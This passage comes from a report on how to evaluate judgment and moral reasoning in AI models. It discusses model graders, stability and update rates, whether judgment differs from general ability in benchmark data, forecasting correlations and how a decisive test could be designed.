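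Ratings from people who want advice can change with the question they are asked. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants rated GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equally when asked which answer was best overall, but preferred GPT-4o when asked about long-term benefit. They were guessing about the long term, since nobody followed the advice to see how it turned out.

### Language models as raters

Testing many models on many dilemmas would produce more answers than trained people could easily score. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) tested whether language models could do the scoring. The models had to detect intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for compromise in 347 accounts of workplace conflict by Canadian and American adults. The researchers then compared the results with human experts' coding.

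The models agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. That figure alone could be misleading. If two raters each found humility in a random 10% of the accounts, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, mostly because both would have marked it absent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The median kappa for the best models was 0.80, meaning they achieved four fifths of the possible improvement over chance agreement. That is high for such vague qualities, though the models did somewhat worse on intellectual humility.

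People wrote all of these accounts about their own lives. A grader that recognises humility in a worker's story of an argument with a manager may still give credit for stock phrases in a chatbot's advice. The human coders might make the same mistake, and then their high agreement with the grader would hide it.

Newer evidence shows that model graders can identify what an answer appeals to. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini read replies to everyday dilemmas and chose which of two values each reply relied on most, or answered "both equally" or "neither". It was right for all 36 replies that paired a value with the recommendation it usually supports, and for 32 of the 36 that paired a value with the opposite recommendation. The researchers designed each reply to express one value, so this was easier than judging whether a reply weighed the two values well.

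*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a "bootstrapping problem" with using one model to judge another's moral sensitivity, because we would first need to know that the judge is morally sensitive. It proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case after changes that shouldn't matter morally. This method doesn't require grading individual answers, but a model that overlooks the same important feature every time would pass.

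### Testing when advice should change

In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (October 2026), Md. Jalil Piran proposes a test that also checks for consistent mistakes. A model advises on a situation that develops in stages. Some stages add facts that should change the advice, while others add only pressure or irrelevant details.

Before any model is tested, a panel writes down what counts as an acceptable response at each stage. Its members are two specialists, two representatives of the people affected, and two ethical or institutional reviewers. Where reasonable people hold different values, the panel can write several sets of standards, and Piran would report a separate result for each.

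A response at stage t is adequate (Aₜ = 1) if the panel's standards allow its action, its stated confidence fits the evidence, and its justification is consistent with both the action and the evidence. Otherwise, Aₜ = 0.

A change is material (μₜ = 1) if it gives a reason to reconsider some part of the decision, and immaterial (μₜ = 0) otherwise. The recommendation may stay the same after a material change, for example if new evidence should only lower the adviser's confidence.

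A model is stable if its response was adequate before an immaterial change, is still adequate afterwards, and keeps the same commitments. Let Sₜ = 1 if it keeps them. Rewording the advice doesn't count as breaking a commitment, but dropping a required safeguard does. Leaving out the weights that Piran gives to different scenarios, the two main rates are

update rate = sum of μₜAₜ ÷ sum of μₜ

stability rate = sum of (1 − μₜ)Aₜ₋₁AₜSₜ ÷ sum of (1 − μₜ)Aₜ₋₁

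The update rate is the share of material changes after which the response is adequate. The stability rate counts only immaterial changes that follow an adequate response, so a model gets no credit for repeating a mistake.

The dispute over the house can serve as an example with three stages:

| Stage | New information | Type of change | Adequate advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clara's debts aren't due for three years, and Ruth has no income and nowhere else to live | – | Ruth stays for now |
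| 1 | Clara's lender demands repayment within 60 days, and no bank will lend against the house | Material | Sell, and use part of the money to house Ruth |
| 2 | Ruth says again, more angrily, that she has earned the house | Immaterial | Still sell |

Four advisers would get these results:

| Adviser | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | Update rate | Stability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the advice at stage 1 and keeps to it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
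| Says throughout that Ruth should stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0/1 | Undefined |
| Changes the advice at stage 1, then gives in to Ruth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Says throughout that they should sell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |

The test correctly penalises the adviser who ignores the lender and the one who gives in to anger. But the last adviser gets full marks on both rates without ever changing the advice, because the changed facts happen to support it. To address this, Piran would also report how often a model revised its recommendation. The planned study also uses longer scenarios, each with three material changes, and an adviser who never changes the advice is unlikely to be right after all three.

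Raters would also score each stage on seven criteria, including the use of evidence, attention to the people affected and awareness of long-term consequences. An answer scores 1 out of 4 on an element it only acknowledges, as answer A does throughout, and 3 or more only if the element properly shapes the decision. Cautious wording and lists of stakeholders earn no points by themselves. A model also fails the stage if it gives firm advice without asking for an essential fact it could have got in time, even if the advice happens to be right.

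The headline score is the lowest of the nine components (the seven criteria and the two rates), multiplied by 100. A model with 0.75 for long-term consequences and at least 0.80 for everything else scores 75. This means a model can't make up for ignoring consequences by writing eloquently about values. However, the lowest of several uncertain numbers is itself very uncertain. In one of Piran's simulations, with two components almost tied and 24 scenarios in each subject area, the procedure identified the truly weakest component only 64% of the time.

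Piran's framework is an unvalidated plan for a test. The evidence so far consists of three simplified computer simulations and 71 exploratory records, in which evaluators, mostly physicians, used an earlier rubric to rate six chatbot set-ups on five medical emergencies. That rubric didn't specify what counted as an adequate response, so Piran couldn't calculate the update or stability rates, and no AI system has a score on the framework's central measures.

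The full study may also be difficult to carry out because it would need 256 scenarios and up to 1.24 million individual ratings. Piran would let a model grader help with screening only after it had been calibrated against human ratings, and people would check every problem it flagged and a fifth of the cases it didn't.

### Whether good answers come from good reasons

A similar problem arises with moral questions. Many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The New York Times's ethics column, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. Joshua May, a philosopher there, worked with Google DeepMind and other universities on a roadmap in *Nature*, in which Haas and colleagues (2026) explain why this preference is not enough to show moral competence. They distinguish moral performance, or giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, or giving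 those answers because of the morally relevant considerations.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three obstacles from the roadmap. A model may be reproducing moral reasoning from its training data (the facsimile problem). Moral decisions involve many interacting considerations, not all of which matter in a given case. And a model can produce arguments from several incompatible moral outlooks without having a stable one of its own.

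For the facsimile problem, the roadmap proposes writing cases that can't be in models' training data. To deal with the many considerations that can affect a judgment, testers would change one detail of a case at a time, as in the altered versions of the swine flu file. For example, lying to a spouse becomes acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. There is no simple test for differences between cultures, so the roadmap suggests an international effort to write separate evaluations.

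Earlier models often reacted to changes that shouldn't matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers were highly sensitive to how the options were labeled, such as "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Labels are morally irrelevant, so at least some of those judgments depended on something other than moral reasons.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas in which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each case. Strong models' open answers had met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't include everything relevant. So they asked the models to list criteria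 too.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points in their lists, compared with 68% to 72% in their essays on the same cases. The lists also included many points that the philosophers had left out, although a large share of these were about method, such as offering practical steps.

Zhu and Lazar then found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. Some combined two requirements, such as that something be "suitable and humane". After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, the average score for the original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

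This is good evidence that the first scores were too low, but weaker evidence of good moral reasoning, because very small models did almost as well. LLaMA 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' points, and Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 under the rewritten criteria, compared with 89.9 for GPT-5.4. Even small models may know the basic considerations, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, but the rewritten criteria may also be so general that almost any long, sensible essay meets them. No philosophers wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

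The two works disagree less than they seem to. Zhu and Lazar show that models can name the relevant considerations, but say their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons. The roadmap concerns whether those considerations determine the model's answer. For example, a model could list Clara's debt among the relevant facts and still give the same advice whether or not the lender wanted the money.

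Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, links them to reasons, reaches a coherent judgment, and notices when information is missing. They object that in most earlier tests the relevant features are already picked out for the model. According to Zhu and Lazar, Kilov and colleagues found that models matched or surpassed people under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant factors could shift the models' judgments. If so, picking out the important facts from a mass of detail is harder for models than discussing facts already picked out for them.

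Changing one fact at a time gives the best available evidence about a model's reasons, because it doesn't depend on the model's own account of them, but the evidence is still incomplete. A model that recommends selling the house when the lender demands payment may base its advice on the sisters' interests, or it may have learned that stories with a deadline usually end in a sale. Separating these explanations would take many different cases, including some where the deadline turns out to be a bluff.

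### Whether wisdom needs a lived life

The sociologist Monika Ardelt argued in 2004 that even the Berlin interviews measure knowledge rather than wisdom. Ardelt held that wisdom is a quality of people, and that what they write down is only knowledge until a reader has enough life experience to understand it.

*Architectural Wisdom* gives a more technical version of this objection. An AI agent with no lasting memory can't carry its failures from one task to the next, so it can't regret them or learn why its reasoning went wrong. If it gave Ruth and Clara bad advice last year, it will advise the next family as though that had never happened. Developers can partly solve this by giving an agent a record of its past advice and the results, which may be enough to prevent the same mistake even if the agent feels no regret.

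The behavioural reply is to define wisdom by what an adviser does. Piran calls it a "bounded behavioral construct" that implies neither consciousness nor moral personhood. Ruth and Clara need an adviser who asks about the lender, changes the advice when the deadline changes and doesn't give in to anger. Whether the adviser has ever lost a parent matters to them only if it affects this behaviour. Solomon's paradox, the finding that people reason better about other people's problems than their own, suggests that having no personal stake can even help.

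This reply is convincing if the aim is to choose an adviser, but it doesn't show that a model is a wise person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. A high score on a dilemma test would not show that a model has any of these qualities.

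A model's lack of life experience could also affect how carefully it gives advice, because people who have suffered from their own bad advice have a reason to be careful even when nobody is scoring them. A model may handle the kinds of dilemma its developers test well and be careless with others. Researchers could check for this by following one system for months as it advises the same people, including after some of its advice has failed.

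## Whether judgment scores differ from general ability scores

A model that does well on a test of forecasting, triage or family advice may have good judgment, or it may just do well on everything. If these tests measure only general ability, they are an expensive way to get a ranking that mathematics and coding scores already give. On JusticeAxis, the models that came closest to the courts' decisions were also the ones that named the right charge, which suggests the test measures general ability. But two models that roughly tie on a general index scored 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work, which suggests judgment is a separate skill.

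### Why correlations between tests can mislead

Researchers can check this by giving many models tests of both judgment and general ability and seeing whether the same models do well on both. Epoch AI made a similar comparison among established benchmarks, using the order in which they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

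A third factor can produce figures like these even if the tests don't measure a single ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, children with bigger feet spell better because they tend to be older. Release date and size have a similar effect on AI models' scores. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart rank in the same order on almost any test.

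Comparing only models of similar age and size removes much of this effect, but it leaves few models, and their scores are close together, so chance has more influence on their order. A low correlation between test scores in this group is therefore weak evidence that the tests measure different skills.

Unreliable tests also lower correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the differences in its scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than chance. Psychologists estimate what the correlation would be with perfectly reliable tests by using this formula:

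corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If a judgment test and a general test correlate at 0.70 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.70 ÷ √0.56, or about 0.94. A researcher who looked only at the 0.70 might conclude that the judgment test measures a separate skill, although the two tests would rank models almost identically without that error. The effect is larger for less reliable tests, such as the German teamwork test. A test with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at only 0.67 with a general test with a reliability of 0.9, even if both measured exactly the same ability.

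The correction can also overstate the overlap. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.87. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.50 to 1.17, although no correlation can exceed 1. The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are unrelated. They would be related if the same model graded both tests and gave longer answers higher scores. The reliabilities have to be estimated from AI models' scores, since a test that separates pilot applicants well may barely separate chatbots.

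### What remains after removing a general factor

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests. Psychologists developed it to study intelligence, and in people a single general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in language models' scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three among 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor that explained about 66% of the differences among 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM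 Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left after removing the general factor, which accounted for about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A second factor was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

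Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in a contingent world, judgment would stop improving if developers didn't train it.

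Model size may be responsible for part of the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, analyses 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Most of the overlap therefore remains, and it might come from a real general ability or from other differences between models, such as the quality of their training data.

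Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. In an analysis that included size and rescaled the scores, the largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the rescaling, rather than size, seems to have broken up the general factor.

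Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the differences among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

Factor analysis can also miss a skill entirely, because a skill appears as a factor only if models differ in it, as the ADeLe Team, which advocates another method, points out. If every current model is equally bad at recognising when an analogy breaks down, factor analysis will not find that skill. These studies also used mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They hardly measured judgment, so they can't show whether it is separate from general ability.

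### Forecasting accuracy and general ability

Researchers have published correlations between judgment and general ability mainly for forecasting. In 2024, *ForecastBench* found a correlation of −0.68 between models' Brier scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between Brier scores and the computing power used in training was −0.67. Lower Brier scores are better, so more capable models tended to forecast more accurately.

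The Forecasting Research Institute has also published results from its *Freeciv* benchmark, including small pilots of causal questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave 30 models a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and asked 4,655 yes-or-no questions about later turns, such as whether a civilisation's treasury would exceed a given amount. The models' accuracy on these questions correlated at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index and at 0.43 with their accuracy on ForecastBench's dataset questions.

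If forecasting were a separate skill, two tests of it should agree with each other more than either agrees with a general index. Here they don't. A partial correlation makes the comparison more exact by estimating how closely two scores, A and B, are related among models with the same general ability, G:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) ÷ √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Lee and colleagues report that accuracy in the game has a correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on ForecastBench and 0.48 with general ability. If the correlation between ForecastBench accuracy and general ability is still about 0.68, as it was in 2024, then the correlation between the two tests falls to 0.16 after controlling for general ability. With 30 models, the margin of error is nearly 0.4, so the true value could easily be zero. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different models and measures of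 general ability, but it is not evidence of a separate forecasting skill that carries over from one test to the other.

However, changing the scoring rule can reverse the link between forecasting and general ability. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of values as well as yes-or-no forecasts. For example, a model might give a 10% chance that a treasury will hold less than 200 gold and a 90% chance that it will hold less than 900. When forecasting 210 turns ahead, the longest horizon, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45) but worse when the score took account of the whole range (−0.42).

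A hypothetical epidemic shows how this can happen. There are 1,000 cases a week, and the number is doubling weekly. Two models give a 90% chance that weekly cases will exceed 2,000 in ten weeks. But one model's high estimate is 20,000, while the other extends the curve to a million. A lockdown then cuts weekly cases to 500. Both models get the same Brier score, 0.81, but the second model's range forecast scores far worse.

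Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models forecast less accurately when growth accelerated and then collapsed. In simulated epidemics of this kind, the correlation between general ability and accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when growth was steady before the collapse. Correlations were also negative in real data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. More capable models were better at recognising the accelerating curve, but they kept extrapolating it for too long.

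Missing context was part of the problem, since the main tests gave the models only unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19, more capable models did better again. Context made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

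Knowing when a trend will stop is close to what people mean by judgment, and here it did not improve with general ability. But the models scored at most 155 on the Epoch index, well below the best models of late 2026. The researchers also limited how much the models could reason on the real data, though this probably doesn't explain the result, because models that reasoned normally in the game showed an even stronger reversal.

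### Ability profiles

A general index gives each model one number. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, instead give each model a profile of 18 abilities. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the study as led by the University of Cambridge. The method, called ADeLe, works in four steps:

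1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how much each task demands of each ability, from 0 to 5 or more, using written rubrics.
2. The model under test attempts more than 16,000 tasks from 20 benchmarks.
3. For each ability, the researchers select the tasks on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level.
4. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

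If a model solves 90% of the tasks at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 50% at level 4, its ability is about 4, the level at which it solves half the tasks. Unlike a factor score, this number doesn't change when other models are added to the sample.

According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the ratings also explain why the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another. The second benchmark is more demanding. A low score on a judgment test may likewise mean the test is hard rather than that the model lacks a particular skill.

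Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model to predict that model's success on new tasks, using the task ratings and the model's past results. They score the program by the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a task the model solves than to one the model fails. Guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the ADeLe Team reports 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft's claim of about 88% accuracy on new tasks seems to refer to the first figure, which measures how well the program ranks questions rather than how often its predictions are right.

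Predictions are less accurate for entirely new benchmarks. In versions of the program that used fewer or broader scales, the average score across 15 models fell to about 0.74. Some of the program's predictive power also has little to do with thinking skills. A program given only how unusual a task was, how long it would take and how easily someone could guess the answer scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks.

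Four of the scales come close to judgment:

| Scale | Example of a demanding task |
|---|---|
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Deciding which diagnoses a patient's symptoms rule out and which need more tests |
| Critical thinking | Weighing the arguments and evidence in a complex court case |
| Identifying relevant information | Working out a phone's true battery life from conflicting reviews and data |
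| Mind modelling and social cognition | Predicting how several people's beliefs and wishes will affect what they do |

The demand for calibration was the most useful rating for predicting whether a model would succeed. Social cognition was the least useful, but it was the main demand of only a few hundred tasks, so this is weak evidence about its importance.

These scales still don't measure judgment as this report defines it, because the tasks come from checkable tests such as mathematics problems and law school entrance exams. One of the rubric's hardest examples of calibration is deciding whether to buy shares during an international crisis, and no benchmark has an answer key for that decision. The profiles also don't prove that models have 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance.

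Researchers could look for a separate skill by rating the tasks in a judgment test and using the profiles to predict each model's results from its performance on exams. If the predictions were as accurate as they are for a new exam, the judgment test would probably add little. If some models consistently did better or worse than predicted, the profiles would be missing something about judgment.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

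Situational judgment tests and wisdom interviews were built for people, and we can't assume that their scores mean the same thing for a model. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this for questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality by comparing 17 models' scores with their behaviour in related tasks. For sexism, they looked for stereotyped language in reference letters for male and female candidates. For racism, they asked the models where in a city a white or a Black person should rent a home, and for morality, they asked for advice on real dilemmas.

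The models' questionnaire scores had weak or negative correlations with their behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women were full of phrases about warmth and generosity. A less serious problem was that one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. The questionnaires did better on two other checks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, and models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as people do.

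One explanation is that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 17 models, and even the correlation of 0.47 has a confidence interval that just reaches zero. But a test needs positive evidence that it predicts behaviour, and Jung and colleagues found none.

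This result applies most directly to questionnaires about attitudes. A test that asks for the best response to a colleague also measures knowledge, and may predict behaviour better. Such tests modestly predict job performance in people, but we have no comparable evidence for models. A chatbot that chooses the mediating response in a multiple-choice question might still take sides when a real colleague complains to it. Two borrowed tests could also agree with each other without predicting behaviour, as the questionnaires on sexism and racism did.

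### One ability or several

People who think judgment is mostly general ability can point out that it depends on skills ordinary benchmarks reward, such as understanding a long document, keeping several facts in mind and noticing a contradiction. The same general factor appears in very different samples of models, and scores on benchmarks of different kinds correlate almost as strongly as scores on benchmarks of the same kind. On yes-or-no questions, forecasting scores track the general index. Many apparent exceptions come from small samples or unreliable tests, and correcting for unreliability would shrink them.

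The case for separate skills is that some generally strong models fail at specific tasks. OpenAI's o3 could not predict which research ideas would work, although GPT-4.1, a weaker reasoner, learned to do so with special training. GPT-5 usually recognised which value an invented character put first, but seldom recognised when the character was torn between values. Merrill and colleagues found that the same models became better by one measure of forecasting and worse by another, which is even harder to reconcile with a single ability.

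Both sides could be right about different skills. General ability may be necessary for good judgment but not sufficient, much as a surgeon needs to know anatomy but may still operate on patients who shouldn't have surgery. Most failures among weak models would then come from lack of ability, and the two kinds of score would rise together. Differences in judgment would appear only among strong models, the ones people would consider using for important decisions. Samples that include models as old as GPT-2 are therefore badly suited to detecting these differences.

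### Designing a decisive test

The decisive test is whether judgment scores predict the results of real decisions among models with the same general ability. Researchers would need to score each model's general ability, judgment, and success at making decisions. The judgment and decision scores must not share an answer key, because a model that had learned to give the answers one panel of experts prefers would then do well on both.

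Randomised trials could supply the decisions. Before a trial began, each model would read about the organisation and recommend one of two options, such as two ways of reminding patients about appointments. The trial would then test both options, including the one the model rejected, and show which worked better. With 400 decisions, a model's success rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Piran's simulations with 24 scenarios per subject suggest that far fewer decisions would not be enough. Trials leave out decisions whose goals people dispute, so this design would test only part of judgment.

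The researchers would then calculate the partial correlation between judgment scores and decision scores, holding general ability scores fixed. But errors in the general score can make the judgment test look useful even if it measures no separate ability, because a second measure of the same ability improves the estimate, as a second thermometer would for temperature. If there were only one ability, and the general, judgment and decision scores had reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the partial correlation would still be 0.38. Raising the reliability of the general score to 0.98, by combining many benchmarks, would reduce it to 0.06.

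The number of models is a bigger obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need roughly these numbers of independent models:

| True partial correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 86 |
| 0.2 | 195 |

Models from one developer are not independent, because they share training data and methods, and each usually builds on the last. If differences between developers accounted for 60% of the variation between models, 60 models, five from each of 12 developers, would contain about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding more models from the same 12 developers could never raise that number above 20. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take 86 independent model families, probably far more than there are developers training strong models from scratch.

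Comparing models within a family partly solves this problem. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal when they looked only at OpenAI's models. They also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Greater size and the extra training each made forecasts of collapsing epidemics worse. The Llama comparison is better evidence about causes than a correlation across companies, but it covers only one family.

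A similar experiment could test judgment. Researchers would make two versions of each of ten base models from different developers, giving one extra training on judgment tasks and the other the same amount of training on other material. They would adjust the training until both versions had the same general ability score, then compare their decisions in trials. If the judgment-trained versions scored higher on the judgment test but made no better decisions in the trials, they would have learned the test rather than better judgment. If all ten also made better decisions, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since ten fair coins all land heads once in 1,024 tries on average.
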